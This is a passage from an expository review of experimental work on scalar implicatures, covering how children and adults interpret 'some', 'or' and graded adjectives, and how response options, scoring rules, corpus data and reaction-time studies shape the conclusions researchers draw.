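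But hearing "all" during the session cannot be enough, because Noveck's children judged sentences with "all" alongside those with "some" and still accepted the one about giraffes. Skordos and Papafragou, as summarised in *Some Pieces Are Missing*, propose that children consider "all" when it is relevant to the conversation, which would explain the results from the contests and the treasure hunt. *Group Construal and Preschoolers' Generation of Scalar Implicatures* (Eliatamby and Prasada, 2026) adds another condition, that children see the objects as a group. Four- and five-year-olds read "some" as "some but not all" when there were many objects, which people tend to see as a single group. Describing a small number of objects as a "family" also helped. A child who sees three separate animals may have no whole in mind for "all" to refer to.

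Others suspect that children have the knowledge they need but find the inference too much work. Judging a puppet adds to that work, so Huang and Snedeker (2009) tracked people's eyes instead of asking for judgements. Participants saw a display in which one girl had some of the socks and another had all of the soccer balls, and heard, "Point to the girl with some of the socks." Adults' eye movements showed that they took "some" to exclude the girl with all of the balls. Children's eye movements suggested that they took "some" to fit both girls. This is the best evidence that the difference between children and adults does not come only from being asked for a judgement. For "might" and "must", however, Moscati, Zhan and Zhou found in *Children's on-line processing of epistemic modals* that five-year-olds judged the sentences poorly but looked in different places on hearing the two words.

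### A middle-sized strawberry

Every explanation so far treats a child's "yes" as a sign that the child lacks something needed to notice that the sentence says too little. Katsos and Bishop (2011), in *Pragmatic tolerance*, argued that the child may notice the problem but not think it serious enough to call the speaker wrong.

Participants helped a cartoon character, Mr. Caveman, to learn English by judging whether his descriptions of animations were right. In one animation, a mouse picked up all five carrots and none of the pumpkins, and Mr. Caveman said, "The mouse picked up some of the carrots." Other descriptions said too little without using a word from a scale such as "some" and "all". For example, a dog painted a triangle and a heart, and Mr. Caveman said only that it had painted the triangle. Twenty children aged five and six rejected 26 per cent of the sentences with "some" and 31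 per cent of the others, while twenty adults rejected every sentence of both kinds.

The experimenters then gave the same sentences to eighteen other children, who rewarded Mr. Caveman with a small, a big or a huge strawberry. Children who do not notice that a true answer says too little should give it the huge strawberry, just as they would a true and informative one. Sixteen of the eighteen consistently gave such answers the big strawberry, and the other two gave them the small one. The children gave the huge strawberry only to true and informative answers, and generally gave the small one to false answers. All ten adults used the scale as the children did.

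This result also bears on the idea that children cannot find the right alternatives. Children accepted Mr. Caveman's answer when it left out the heart, which was on the screen, about as often as they accepted "some" in place of "all". Difficulty with "all" cannot explain why they accepted the omission. But tolerance does not explain Barner's result, because his four-year-olds accepted a sentence that was false. Both explanations may be right, given that Katsos and Bishop's children were a year or two older.

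Katsos and Bishop gave the two tasks to different children. Walter Schaeken and his colleagues had the same children judge the same sentences both ways, and the children again chose the middle of the scale more often for underinformative sentences. They also gave fewer pragmatic answers when the sentences described Euler circles (overlapping circles that stand for sets) than when they described drawings, so difficulty also matters. *Over-informative children* (Davies and Katsos, 2010) extended the idea of tolerance to speakers who say too much.

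Adults are also tolerant when they can comment freely. In the right-or-wrong version, 12 per cent of their objections to "some" and 33 per cent of those to the other weak sentences were indirect. One adult said, "yes, he picked up all of them", and another called the answer "half right, half wrong". Earlier experimenters could not record such remarks because adults answered on paper by ticking one of two boxes.

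Katsos and Bishop also question whether rejecting such a sentence shows that the listener drew the implicature. Drawing it takes at least two steps. The listener has to see that the speaker could have said something stronger, and then conclude that the stronger statement is false. Someone who has just watched the mouse take every carrot can stop after the first step and object that Mr. Caveman should have said "all", without taking him to mean "not all". Papafragou and Musolino had considered this possibility and thought it unlikely, since children corrected Minnie spontaneously and responded to the contexts that encourage implicatures. Katsos and Bishop have the better argument here, because a listener who only wants a fuller description would also supply "all" and be more demanding about the result of a contest.

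To try to avoid the problem of tolerance, they asked fifteen more children to choose among four pictures. Mr. Caveman said, "In my story, the mouse picked up some of the carrots", and the pictures showed three carrots taken, all five carrots taken, three pumpkins taken or five pumpkins taken. Children pointed to the three carrots 83 per cent of the time and to all five carrots only 7 per cent of the time, which was not reliably different from adults. The children didn't have to decide how strict to be, because they were looking for the best match. Even so, a child could avoid the picture of five carrots simply because "some" describes it poorly.

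### The adults as a yardstick

The rate at which adults reject underinformative "some" varies about as much as the rate for children, but developmental studies usually treat the adult rate as fixed and describe children by how far they fall short of it. The figures below give both rates. The last row comes from *Children's Acquisition of Homogeneity in Plural Definite Descriptions*, a study of young French speakers.

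| Experiment | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| *When children are more logical than adults*, ages 8 and 10 | 13% | 59% |
| Papafragou and Musolino, age 5, no training | 12.5% | 92.5% |
| Papafragou and Musolino, age 5, training and contests | 52.5% | – |
| Guasti and colleagues, age 7, no training | 12% | 50% |
| Guasti and colleagues, age 7, training | 48% | – |
| Katsos and Bishop, ages 5 and 6, right or wrong | 26% | 100% |
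| *Children's Acquisition of Homogeneity* | 46% | 50% |

The gap between children and adults is 80 percentage points in one experiment and four in another. Some of this variation clearly comes from differences in the scoring and the question, which would change the figures even if everybody understood "some" in the same way. Katsos and Bishop counted indirect objections as rejections, and without these, the adults' rejection rate falls to 88 per cent. Papafragou and Musolino asked whether Minnie had answered well, which invites more criticism than asking whether a sentence is true.

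### How the scoring changes the result

Experimenters need a linking hypothesis to infer from a "false" response that a participant drew an implicature. The hypothesis is easy to overlook when there are only two response options, but adding a middle option forces experimenters to decide how to count it. Jasbi, Waldon and Degen (2019), in *Linking Hypothesis and Number of Response Options Modulate Inferred Scalar Implicature Rate*, measured how much this decision affects the inferred rate of implicature.

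Two hundred people recruited online saw cards showing one or two animals and judged guesses about them by a blindfolded character called Bob. Bob was blindfolded because "a cat or a dog" normally suggests that the speaker doesn't know which, and would sound strange from someone who could see the card. Each participant judged 24 guesses. The critical ones were about cards with two animals, such as a cat and a dog. For that card, "There is a cat" is true but might convey "only a cat", and "There is a cat or a dog" is true but might convey "not both".

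Every group saw the same kinds of card and guess, but the answer options varied. One group could choose only "wrong" or "right", and a second could also choose "neither". A third group chose from "wrong", "kinda wrong", "kinda right" and "right", and a fourth had all five options. Jasbi and colleagues then scored every answer in two ways. What they call the Strong link counts only "wrong" as an implicature, while the Weak link counts any answer short of "right". If a third of people each chose "wrong", "neither" and "right", the implicature rate would be one third on the Strong link and two thirds on the Weak link, so the choice of link would determine whether a majority appeared to draw the implicature.

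| Response options | "A cat", Strong link | "A cat", Weak link | "A cat or a dog", Strong link | "A cat or a dog", Weak link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 14% | 14% | 38% | 38% |
| Three | 8% | 20% | 23% | 34% |
| Four | 2% | 73% | 6% | 61% |
| Five | 2% | 76% | 6% | 63% |

With four or five options, the rate for "a cat" is either almost zero or about three quarters, depending on the scoring method. Most of the difference comes from "kinda right", which people chose far more often than "neither" or "kinda wrong". They evidently considered a weak description right to a lesser degree. In the group with three options, where "neither" was the only compromise, few people chose it, and the rates from the two scoring methods did not differ reliably.

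With two response options, "or" appears to produce an implicature nearly three times as often as the plain "a cat", but with four or five options and the Weak link, "a cat" appears to do so more often. Any study that ranks expressions by how often people enrich them could therefore get a ranking that depends on how many response options participants had.

Answers to the control sentences are evidence against the Weak link, even if a two-way choice hides people's reservations. When a card showed just one of the animals, "There is a cat or a dog" was true on both readings, but 26 per cent of the answers in the four-option group were "kinda right". The Weak link would count those answers as implicatures, although the implicature, "not both", was true of the card. People also gave intermediate answers when the guess was false. For "There is a cat and a dog" on a card with only one of them, 46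 per cent chose "wrong", 32 per cent "kinda wrong" and 19 per cent "kinda right". On a finer scale, participants seem to rate how good a description is, and saying less than one could is only one of the things that make a description worse.

The experiment used "or" and simple descriptions, so the exact figures may not carry over to "some". Bob was also guessing, and people may judge a lucky guess more generously than a report. Even with these limits, the results show that a rate means little without the response options and scoring rule behind it.

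### Judging as a speaker would

Jasbi and colleagues suggest a different link altogether. Following earlier work by Judith Degen and Noah Goodman, they propose that people who judge a sentence ask themselves how likely a cooperative speaker would be to use it. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) gives the same advice, to model truth-value judgements as production and not comprehension. Write S(u | s) for the probability that such a speaker would choose utterance u in situation s. The participant has a threshold, θ, and answers as follows:

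- "right" if S(u | s) ≥ θ
- "wrong" otherwise

Each extra response option adds another, lower threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a speaker who sees a cat and a dog would say "There is a cat and a dog" 70 per cent of the time and "There is a cat or a dog" 5 per cent of the time. A participant who calls a sentence right if speakers would say it at least 3 per cent of the time accepts both, while a stricter participant with a threshold of 10 per cent calls the second wrong. If the stricter participant also had a middle option, with a threshold of 3 per cent, they would choose it for the second sentence. The two participants can agree completely about what speakers say and mean, and differ only in how strict they are.

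This explains why intermediate options draw answers away from "wrong", and why training and instructions have such large effects. It also makes the testable prediction that nobody will rate a less likely description above a more likely one. But the simplest version treats all false sentences as equally wrong, because a truthful speaker has zero probability of using any of them. Participants nevertheless gave some credit to "a cat and a dog" when the card showed only the cat, apparently because it was half true. A model of their judgements needs to allow for partial truth.

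### People who always answer the same way

If adults reject underinformative sentences 60 per cent of the time, each adult might reject about 60 per cent of them, or about 60 per cent of adults might reject all of them while the rest reject none. These two patterns need different explanations.

Heyman and Schaeken (2015), in *Some Differences in Some*, asked 139 first-year students in Leuven to judge twenty underinformative sentences in Dutch, such as "Some oaks are trees", mixed with twenty controls. They excluded nine students who got too many controls wrong. Earlier researchers had sorted people by an arbitrary cut-off, for example counting someone as consistent if 90 per cent of her answers agreed. Heyman and Schaeken instead used latent class analysis, a statistical method for finding hidden groups of people who answer alike. They fitted models with one to five groups and compared them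 by a score that falls as the fit improves and rises as groups are added, so lower is better. The model with one group scored 3627, two groups 2109, three 2057 and four 2112, so three groups described the answers best.

| Group | Share of students | Average probability of answering "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently enriched | 45% | 0.94 |
| Consistently literal | 34% | 0.05 |
| Mixed | 21% | 0.64 |

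The students gave the enriched answer a little under 60 per cent of the time, close to Bott and Noveck's figure, but only the mixed group, about a fifth of them, answered at close to that rate. Children divide in a similar way. In Katsos and Bishop's right-or-wrong task, thirteen of the twenty children accepted nearly every sentence with "some", four rejected nearly every one, and three wavered. The young French speakers also split into consistent accepters and consistent rejecters.

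Heyman and Schaeken tried to predict which group a student would belong to. A hard-to-read font made no difference, and in a second experiment neither did cognitive abilities or personality traits. Only the time students spent on the underinformative sentences helped predict their group. Faster students were more likely to interpret the sentences literally.

The students judged all twenty sentences in one sitting, so anyone who decided that "Some oaks are trees" was true had good reason to judge "Some ants are insects" the same way. Their consistency shows that people adopt a policy and keep to it, but it does not establish that some people understand "some" as "some but not all" and others do not. It is also unclear whether they would adopt the same policy a month later. In Guasti's experiment, the effect of training vanished within a week, which suggests that at least some policies do not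 last.

### What "true" can show

Whether people judge "Some elephants are mammals" true is good evidence about what "some" means. If "not all" were a fixed part of its meaning, competent speakers should reject the sentence about as firmly as "Some elephants are insects". But a large minority of adults accept it, and people given more than two response options rate such sentences below true and informative ones but above false ones. This supports Grice's view that "not all" is not part of the word's fixed meaning. It does not favour Grice over the grammatical account, which also allows a literal reading of the sentence, without "not all".

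Answering "true" to "some" where "all" holds is poor evidence that a person failed to see what "some" usually conveys. She may have noticed that "all" would have been better and still thought the sentence true, as participants who gave Mr. Caveman middle-sized strawberries seem to have done. The same caution applies to the language models in *Neither True nor False* (2026), which almost always answered "True" in such cases. A high acceptance rate among children doesn't by itself show whether they never thought of "all" or thought of it and were lenient.

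Comparisons are safer than single rates, provided that the response options, scoring and instructions stay the same. Guasti's story about the treasure made children reject "some" more often, so it must have changed something, though perhaps only how much detail they expected. Participants also already know the facts, and changing the buttons or the scoring cannot fix that. Someone who has seen the mouse take every carrot cannot learn from "some" that a few were left. To find out whether hearers draw that conclusion, an experimenter has to ask people who have not seen the carrots.

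## Measuring which inferences people draw across words and sentences

In the inference task, participants read a remark, such as "The soup is warm", without seeing the facts. They then say whether they would conclude from it that, according to the speaker, the soup is not hot. Experimenters take "yes" as a sign of the enriched reading and "no" as a sign that the participant understands "warm" as "at least warm", which is compatible with "hot". *Scalar inference calculation through the lens of degree estimates* spells out this linking hypothesis for "good" and "excellent". Participants don't have to decide whether to reject a sentence that is true but unhelpful, so their strictness should matter less. The drawback is that the question supplies the stronger word, which a listener in conversation would have to think of unprompted.

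### Forty-three pairs of words

For years most experimenters tested only "some" and "or", tacitly assuming that other scalar words behave the same way. Ryan Doran and his colleagues questioned this assumption in 2009. Their participants read, for example, that Sam had described Alex's finances as "comfortable", then learned that Alex had just bought four expensive flats, and judged whether Sam's answer was true. They answered "false" for 32 per cent of the sentences with words like "some" and "most", but for only 17 per cent of those with adjectives. The comparison was rough, since "comfortable" sounds like a joking understatement when applied to someone who has just bought four expensive flats.

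*Scalar diversity* (van Tiel, van Miltenburg and colleagues, 2016) used the inference task instead and tested 43 word pairs, 32 of them adjectives. The fullest account of the experiments is in van Tiel's doctoral thesis, *Quantity matters* (2014). In one experiment, 24 people judged bland sentences such as "She is intelligent". In another, 28 people judged fuller ones such as "This student is intelligent". For nine of the pairs, the table gives the share of people who drew the inference, how many people thought of a stronger word when asked for replacements for the weaker one, and how far apart people rated the two words on a scale from 1 to 7.

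| Weaker and stronger word | Inference, bland sentence | Inference, fuller sentence | Thought of a stronger word | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheap, free | 100% | 93% | 0% | 5.5 |
| some, all | 96% | 89% | 67% | 5.8 |
| warm, hot | 75% | 64% | 70% | 5.0 |
| good, excellent | 37% | 32% | 60% | 5.5 |
| believe, know | 21% | 61% | 67% | 5.0 |
| participate, win | 21% | 18% | 7% | 6.4 |
| snug, tight | 12% | 21% | 87% | 2.9 |
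| intelligent, brilliant | 8% | 7% | 17% | 4.7 |
| small, tiny | 4% | 25% | 80% | 4.2 |

Researchers call this variation scalar diversity. The exact order of the words with the lowest rates means little, because each of the 24 participants accounts for 4 per cent, and "small" rose to 25 per cent when the sentences had more content. But the overall pattern held up well, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two experiments. "Some" was close to one extreme.

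### Why "cheap" and "small" differ

The table gives little support for the idea that the rates depend on availability, that is, on how easily the stronger word comes to mind. Availability might matter because a hearer has reason to infer "not hot" only if he thinks the speaker considered saying "hot". But nearly nine in ten people came up with a stronger word for "snug", and few concluded "not tight". Nobody came up with a stronger word for "cheap", yet everybody concluded "not free". Word frequency predicted the rates no better.

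One could object that the question made every stronger word available by mentioning it. Van Tiel replies that Doran's group also varied whether a stronger word appeared in the conversation, and that mentioning one made no difference. The reply is reasonable, though offering the speaker a choice of three words in Doran's experiment did raise the inference rate for adjectives.

The other explanation is distinctness. If two words are hard to tell apart, a speaker may choose the weaker one because she isn't sure that the stronger one applies. Ratings of the distance between the two words predicted the inference to some extent. Whether the stronger word names an end point, as "free", "all" and "impossible" do but "brilliant" does not, also helped predict it. Pairs with an end point produced the inference 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for other pairs. The next table shows how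 much of the variance in people's answers the statistical model attributed to each factor.

| Factor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| How often people thought of a stronger word | under 0.1% |
| Small word class (such as quantifiers) or large one (such as adjectives) | 0.1% |
| Frequency of the stronger word relative to the weaker | 0.3% |
| Tendency of the two words to occur in similar contexts | 0.6% |
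| Rated distance between the words | 2.7% |
| Stronger word names an end point | 10.8% |

Together these factors accounted for 22 per cent of the variance, which is more than the sum of the rows because the factors overlap. Differences between participants and between items that none of the factors captured accounted for another 30 per cent.

Westera and Boleda (2020), in *A closer look at scalar diversity using contextualized semantic similarity*, later reanalysed the same data with a finer measure of how similar two words are, and this time similarity did matter. People drew the inference less often when the words were more similar. This fits distinctness but is the reverse of what availability predicts, since similar words should bring each other to mind. The finer measure improved the analysis only modestly.

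The low rates for adjectives may also come partly from the wording of the question. People often hear "not brilliant" as "rather dim", an effect called negative strengthening. A participant who hears it that way will not conclude that an intelligent student is "not brilliant", even if he thinks the speaker meant "intelligent but no more". *Scalar diversity and negative strengthening* tests how far people strengthen such phrases, for instance from "John is not brilliant" to "John is not intelligent". Van Tiel had considered the problem and thought it minor. Doran's task contained no negated words, and there too the rate for quantifiers was about twice that for adjectives. This is good evidence that negative strengthening does not produce the broad pattern, but it could still distort the rate for a particular pair.

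Relevance is harder to assess. Nearly anyone who might want a cheap thing cares whether it is free, but few people care whether a small thing is tiny. Van Tiel doubted that the question a sentence answers could explain much, because "It is cheap" and "It is small" put the adjective in the same prominent position, yet participants drew the inference at rates of 100 and 4 per cent. However, this only rules out an effect of position. Participants who read a sentence without context have to imagine why somebody said it, and they may imagine different reasons for different words. Van Tiel tentatively suggested that hearers remember how often each word has carried the inference, and use that to judge whether the stronger word would have mattered to the speaker.

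This variation is evidence against any theory on which scalar words as a class carry the inference by default. It doesn't refute Grice, who never claimed that all weak words prompt the inference equally often. It also makes the pairs useful as a graded test, and Cho (2026) gave sixty of them to language models in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

### "Some" on the telephone

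The inference looked nearly universal for "some", so a defender of the default account could accept all this and still rely on that word. But experimenters had written the sentences used to test it. Degen (2015), in *Investigating the distribution of some (but not all) implicatures using corpora*, took hers from recorded telephone calls between strangers. She found 1,748 phrases with "some" and removed those where "not all" could hardly apply, such as "some list", and a few where "some" stood alone, which left 1,363.

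Degen used a paraphrase task that showed participants each remark beside the same remark with "but not all" inserted, after up to ten lines of the preceding conversation. Participants rated how similar the two were, from 1 ("very different meaning") to 7 ("same meaning"). If the speaker already meant "not all", adding the words should not change the meaning. The 243 participants worked online in blocks of twenty remarks, and nearly every remark received ten ratings.

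The average rating was 3.9, but most ratings should have been near 7 if "some" regularly conveyed "not all". About 45 per cent of ratings were above the midpoint and 47 per cent below it, and there were more 1s (19 per cent) than 7s (15 per cent). "I like some country music" averaged 6.9, "I'd love to have some animals" 4.0, and "That would take some planning" 1.4.

This spread is a particular problem for the default account because Levinson justified defaults by the effort they save. Speaking is slow, and he assumed that thinking is quick but still takes some effort, so hearers save effort by drawing certain inferences automatically and cancelling the few that turn out wrong. If the inference fails in about half of real uses, cancelling it would use up much of the effort saved. The result also makes "some" a poor example of Grice's generalized implicatures. Degen proposes replacing Grice's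 distinction between generalized and particularized implicatures with degrees of dependence on context.

The exact figures call for caution because participants first did two practice items and learned from the instructions that one deserved a high rating and the other a low one, so they expected differences. Some low ratings may also reflect bad English, as Degen acknowledges. For example, "That would take some, but not all, planning" is barely grammatical. A Gricean can add that nobody would have said "That would take all planning", so the hearer had no stronger alternative to rule out. This is a reasonable defense of Grice's reasoning, but it does not help a theory on which the inference arises wherever "some" appears.

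Degen calculated that random answers would have given nearly every remark an average rating close to 4, but the actual averages varied much more widely. They also varied systematically with context. Remarks with "some of" tended to get higher ratings ("I sold some of them" averaged 6.8), as the constraint-based account predicts. Ratings also depended on whether the conversation had already introduced the things that "some" picks from, because "not all" makes sense only if there is a known whole.

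Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition*, reused Degen's telephone remarks and added sentences that cancel the implicature. For example, one speaker says, "Some places nail them for tax", and continues, "I think they all do that now." The researchers mixed 46 such items with 225 other implicatures and asked ninety people to rate how likely the implied statement was, again on a seven-point scale. Participants tended to rate the statement above their own average without the added sentence and below it with the sentence. So people do take back these inferences when a speaker gives them reason to, at least across the whole set, where only a minority of items used "some".

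### Three open boxes and a closed one

The inference and paraphrase tasks leave participants to guess what the speaker knew. In *What makes an inference robust?*, Marty, Romoli and colleagues fixed this by adapting Noveck's game with the parrot and the bear. Participants see three open boxes with coloured balls in them and a closed fourth box. A character can see into the open boxes and knows that the closed box has the same contents as one of them. A colour in all three open boxes is therefore certain to be in the closed one, a colour in only one or two is possible, and a colour in none is impossible. The character says something about the closed box, and the participant clicks "Good" or "Bad".

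Suppose each open box contains a single yellow ball. The closed box must then contain a yellow ball and cannot contain a blue one. All four sentences below are literally true, and each becomes false if the participant draws the inference beside it.

| What Sam says about the closed box | Inference | Why the picture makes it false |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible that it contains a yellow ball | Scalar implicature: this is not certain | Yellow is certain |
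| It is possible that it contains either a yellow ball or a blue ball | Free choice: each colour is possible | Blue is impossible |
| It is certain that it contains either a yellow ball or a blue ball | Distributive: each colour is possible | Blue is impossible |
| It contains a yellow ball or a blue ball | Ignorance: Sam doesn't know which | Sam knows it is yellow |

Many linguists have treated all four as products of the same reasoning about what the speaker could have said. If they are, people should draw them at roughly similar rates. Instead, participants drew the three inferences from "or" much more readily than the scalar implicature. (Tsvilodub, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Pragmatics with Machines*, who later put the task into words for language models, summarise the human results.)

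The usual explanation was that hearers get the alternatives in different ways. They have to recall the word "certain" to infer "not certain" from "possible", but the alternatives they need for "or" are parts of the sentence they have just heard, such as "it contains a blue ball". Barner's four-year-olds seem to fit this explanation, since they could exclude an animal they saw but not an "all" they had to think of.

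Marty and colleagues used negative sentences to test the usual explanation for why free choice inferences are robust, which is that their alternatives are parts of the sentence. If Sam says that the box is not certain to contain both a blue ball and a yellow ball, he should convey that neither colour is certain. The alternatives are again parts of the sentence, though it uses "and" instead of "or", so this inference should be as robust as free choice, but it was not. When they kept "or" and put the negation inside it ("either does not contain a blue ball or does not contain a yellow ball"), the inference was robust. Three experiments about what two children were permitted or required to buy at a supermarket gave the same overall result. So the strength of these inferences depends more on the word "or" than on where the alternatives come from. Perhaps "or" makes each of its halves relevant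 in a way that "and" does not, or perhaps free choice is not an implicature at all.

### Two parts of not knowing

Degano, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *The ups and downs of ignorance*, examined the last sentence in the table more closely. They divide the ignorance inference into two parts. Uncertainty means that Sam is not sure of yellow and not sure of blue. Possibility means that he thinks each of them might be there. On the traditional Gricean account, the hearer works out possibility from uncertainty:

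1. Sam said "yellow or blue", so he is certain that at least one of them is in the box.
2. He could have said just "yellow", which is stronger. He didn't, so he is not certain of yellow.
3. For all he knows, then, the box has no yellow ball. In that case it must have a blue one, so he thinks blue is possible.
4. The same argument starting from "blue" shows that he thinks yellow is possible.

A hearer who doesn't accept line 2 cannot reach line 3, so the account predicts that people will not infer possibility without also inferring uncertainty.

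To separate them, the experimenters compared two kinds of picture. In one, all the open boxes contained yellow balls and at least one also contained a blue ball. Sam could be certain of yellow, so uncertainty was false, but blue was still possible. In the other, the open boxes contained only yellow balls, so blue was impossible and both parts were false. Participants accepted "The mystery box contains a yellow ball or a blue ball" 95 per cent of the time for the first kind of picture and 44 per cent for the second. Uncertainty was false in both, so it cannot explain the difference, and participants rarely rejected the sentence when uncertainty was the only part that was false.

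These figures come from the second experiment. An earlier version had put other colours in some boxes, and many people took "yellow or blue" to mean "yellow or blue and nothing else". Participants accepted the sentence only 58 per cent of the time when a green ball was also possible, even though nothing else was wrong with it. The experimenters replaced the extra colours with more yellow balls, and the gap remained.

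The result is a problem for the four-line derivation, but it may have a simpler explanation. Participants may dislike a sentence that mentions blue when the picture contains none, whatever they infer about Sam. To catch people who merely matched colours, Degano and colleagues included negative control sentences, on which matching gives the wrong answer, and excluded anyone who scored below 80 per cent on the controls. This excludes careless participants, but not careful ones who think "or blue" is pointless. The answers to the all-yellow pictures also fell into two clusters, as the Leuven students' answers did, so 44 per cent does not describe a typical participant.

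A related study by Marty, Sonia Ramotowska and others removed the speaker's ignorance. It used sentences about the open boxes, such as "Every visible box contains a yellow ball or a blue ball". On the traditional account, the hearer first infers that not every box has a yellow ball, and then concludes from this that some box has a blue one. According to Tsvilodub and colleagues, people again drew the second inference without the first. The pattern is therefore not limited to judgements about what Sam knows.

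Theorists are still working out what should replace the derivation. *Spreading ignorance* (Marty, Degano and Romoli, 2026) compares two ideas of what an alternative is: something the speaker could have conveyed instead, as Grice's followers assume, or part of the sentence's meaning. If "yellow or blue" presents two possibilities as part of its meaning, a hearer can object that one of them is impossible without first asking why Sam didn't say "yellow".

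### "Some" inside a larger sentence

In the sentence about every visible box, "or" is inside the scope of "every". Linguists have argued most about "some" in this position. "Every student read some of the books" is weaker than "Every student read all of the books", so Grice's reasoning, which works on whole utterances, leads to the conclusion that not every student read them all. Some people also report a stronger reading, on which each student left at least one book unread. This reading requires "not all" to apply inside the sentence, to one student at a time, which linguists call an embedded implicature. The grammatical account produces it easily by putting the silent "only" next to "some". Geurts and van Tiel (2013), in *Embedded scalars*, describe the dispute as being about how much of the interpretation to attribute to pragmatic reasoning and how much to the mechanisms that determine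 when a sentence is true.

Two well-known experiments had opposite results. In 2009 Bart Geurts and Nausicaa Pouscoulous showed people squares and circles joined by lines and asked them to judge sentences such as "All the squares are connected with some of the circles" as "true" or "false". When one square was connected with every circle, which makes the embedded reading false, almost all participants chose "true". In 2011 Emmanuel Chemla and Benjamin Spector gave each letter its own set of circles and had participants rate the sentence "Every letter is connected to some of its circles" on a continuous scale. Ratings were highest when every letter was connected to some but not all of its circles, and clearly lower when a few letters were connected to all of theirs.

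Both the display and the answer options had changed. With separate circles for each letter, participants could easily see whether "some but not all" held in every case. The scale also let them express a preference. Someone who notices both a true and a false reading of a sentence will probably be charitable and choose "true" if the only options are "true" and "false", but she can give a lower rating on a scale. On this view, Geurts and Pouscoulous missed embedded implicatures because their task was not sensitive enough.

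The opposite view is that the scale measured something other than whether people inferred "not all". Van Tiel had found that people think "some" best describes situations where about a third of the things have the property. If a letter has six circles, being connected to two of them is a better example of "some" than being connected to all six. Ratings would then fall as more letters were connected to all their circles, even if nobody inferred "not all". His participants also rated "every" above the bottom of the scale when it was plainly false, as Jasbi's did with "a cat and a dog", so a middling rating need not mean that the sentence is true on one of its readings.

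Typicality does not explain everything Chemla and Spector found. They also tested "Exactly one letter is connected to some of its circles" with pictures in which one letter was connected to only some of its circles and others to all of theirs. The sentence is literally false of these pictures, because several letters are connected to at least one circle, but participants still gave it fairly high ratings. It is true if "some" means "some but not all" inside the sentence. Van Tiel accepts that "some" can have this narrower meaning, but attributes it to what he calls truth-conditional narrowing, not to an implicature. The two sides therefore agree that the meaning can occur inside a sentence, but disagree about how often it does and what produces it. Neither a two-way choice nor a rating can settle what produces it.

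Van Tiel found that the free choice inference from "or" survives under "every", so "Everyone can have an apple or a pear" conveys that everyone can have an apple and everyone can have a pear. On his analysis, the scalar inference from "some" does not survive there, and he concluded that both the pragmatic and the grammatical accounts need extra assumptions to explain the difference.

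## Measuring the time and effort of an inference

People often take "some" to mean "some but not all", but researchers disagree about how they reach that enriched reading. On the default account, hearers reach it immediately, while on the effort account they reach it later and with extra work. To test these accounts, researchers have timed people's answers and reading, given them something else to remember during the task, and tracked their eye movements as they listened.

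As Noveck and Sperber point out, Levinson conceded that nobody had worked out his theory's predictions about processing in detail. Bott and Noveck (2004), in *Some utterances are underinformative*, therefore turned each account into a simple model. In the default model, the hearer has to cancel "not all" to reach the literal reading, so the literal reading should take at least as long as the enriched one. In the model based on relevance theory, the enriched reading should take longer. According to Noveck and Sperber, this last prediction holds only where the context has not already made the enriched reading easy to reach.

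### Timed answers

In 1975, the psychologist Lance Rips came across a relevant result while studying how people sort things into categories. He told one group to read "some" as "some but not all" and another to read it as "some and possibly all". The first group judged sentences like "Some congressmen are politicians" more slowly. But the two groups took part in separate experiments with different sets of sentences, and nobody followed up the result for almost thirty years.

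Bott and Noveck gave both instructions to the same 22 people in separate sessions, using the six types of sentence about elephants, mammals and insects. Participants took about 1.4 seconds to correctly answer "false" to "Some elephants are mammals" under the "not all" instruction, and about 0.8 seconds to correctly answer "true" under the literal instruction. No control sentence took longer than 1.1 seconds under either instruction.

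People might simply be slower to say "false" than "true". The second experiment controlled for this by putting another sentence first, "Mary says the following sentence is false." Participants who read "some" as "not all" now had to agree with Mary, and those who read it literally had to disagree. The enriched reading was still slower. In the third experiment participants had no instructions about "some", and in the fourth they had either 0.9 or 3 seconds to answer. The table gives the results as Noveck and Sperber report them. Times are comparable only within a row, because the procedure changed between experiments.

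| Experiment | Enriched reading | Literal reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Instructed how to read "some" | 1.4 s, 60% correct | 0.8 s, 90% correct |
| 2. Instructed, judging Mary's remark | nearly 6 s, 70% correct | about 4 s, 90% correct |
| 3. No instructions | 3.3 s, 60% of answers | 2.7 s, 40% of answers |
| 4. Answer within 0.9 s | 28% of answers | 72% of answers |
| 4. Answer within 3 s | 44% of answers | 56% of answers |

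The deadline is the most direct test of the two models. If hearers begin with "not all" and cancel it, hurrying them should leave more of them with the enriched reading. It left fewer. The words appeared one at a time and at the same rate in both conditions, so the hurried participants had just as long to read the sentence. Nor were they merely answering badly, since they got between 75 and 88 per cent of the control sentences right. (Users who limit a reasoning model's thinking impose a rough counterpart of this deadline.)

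The third experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. If the faster participants were mostly people who always answer literally, as they were among the students in Leuven, the 0.6-second difference partly reflects a difference between slow and fast people. Heyman and Schaeken warn against treating the link between speed and interpretation as causal. The first experiment doesn't have this problem, because every participant did the task both ways.

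Attempts to repeat the finding have mostly succeeded. Aidan Feeney and colleagues found no such delay in English in 2004 (Bott and Noveck had worked in French). Khorsheed, Md. Rashid and colleagues (2022), in *What second-language speakers can tell us about pragmatic processing*, adapted the third experiment for 213 Malay-speaking undergraduates who knew English as a second language. Enriched answers again took longer, and the delay was greater among the less proficient students. By contrast, Lin (2016), in *Processing of Scalar Inferences by Mandarin Learners of English*, found that learners whose first language was Mandarin accepted "some but not all" more often and faster than "some and possibly all", even under time pressure. Lin concluded that the results favoured the default account. Both studies tested second-language speakers, so that cannot explain the conflict, and no other explanation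 is obvious.

The delay may also depend on the word. In *Scales and scalarity*, Van Tiel, Pankratz and Sun (2019) questioned whether the delay for "some" generalizes to all scalar inferences. They tested several scalar words and did not find the delay for "low" and "scarce". Inferring from "The battery is low" that it isn't empty adds the positive information that some charge is left, whereas inferring "not all" from "some" adds negative information. Negative information is generally harder to process, so part of the delay may come from the content of the inference rather than from pragmatics.

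### Drawing the inference or checking it

That possibility is one form of the main objection to Bott and Noveck's conclusion. To verify the literal reading of "Some elephants are mammals", a participant only has to think of one elephant that is a mammal. To assess "some but not all", she must also look for an elephant that is not a mammal and conclude that there are none. She could reach the enriched reading instantly and then check it slowly because she wants to get the answer right, in which case the experimenters would have timed the check rather than the inference.

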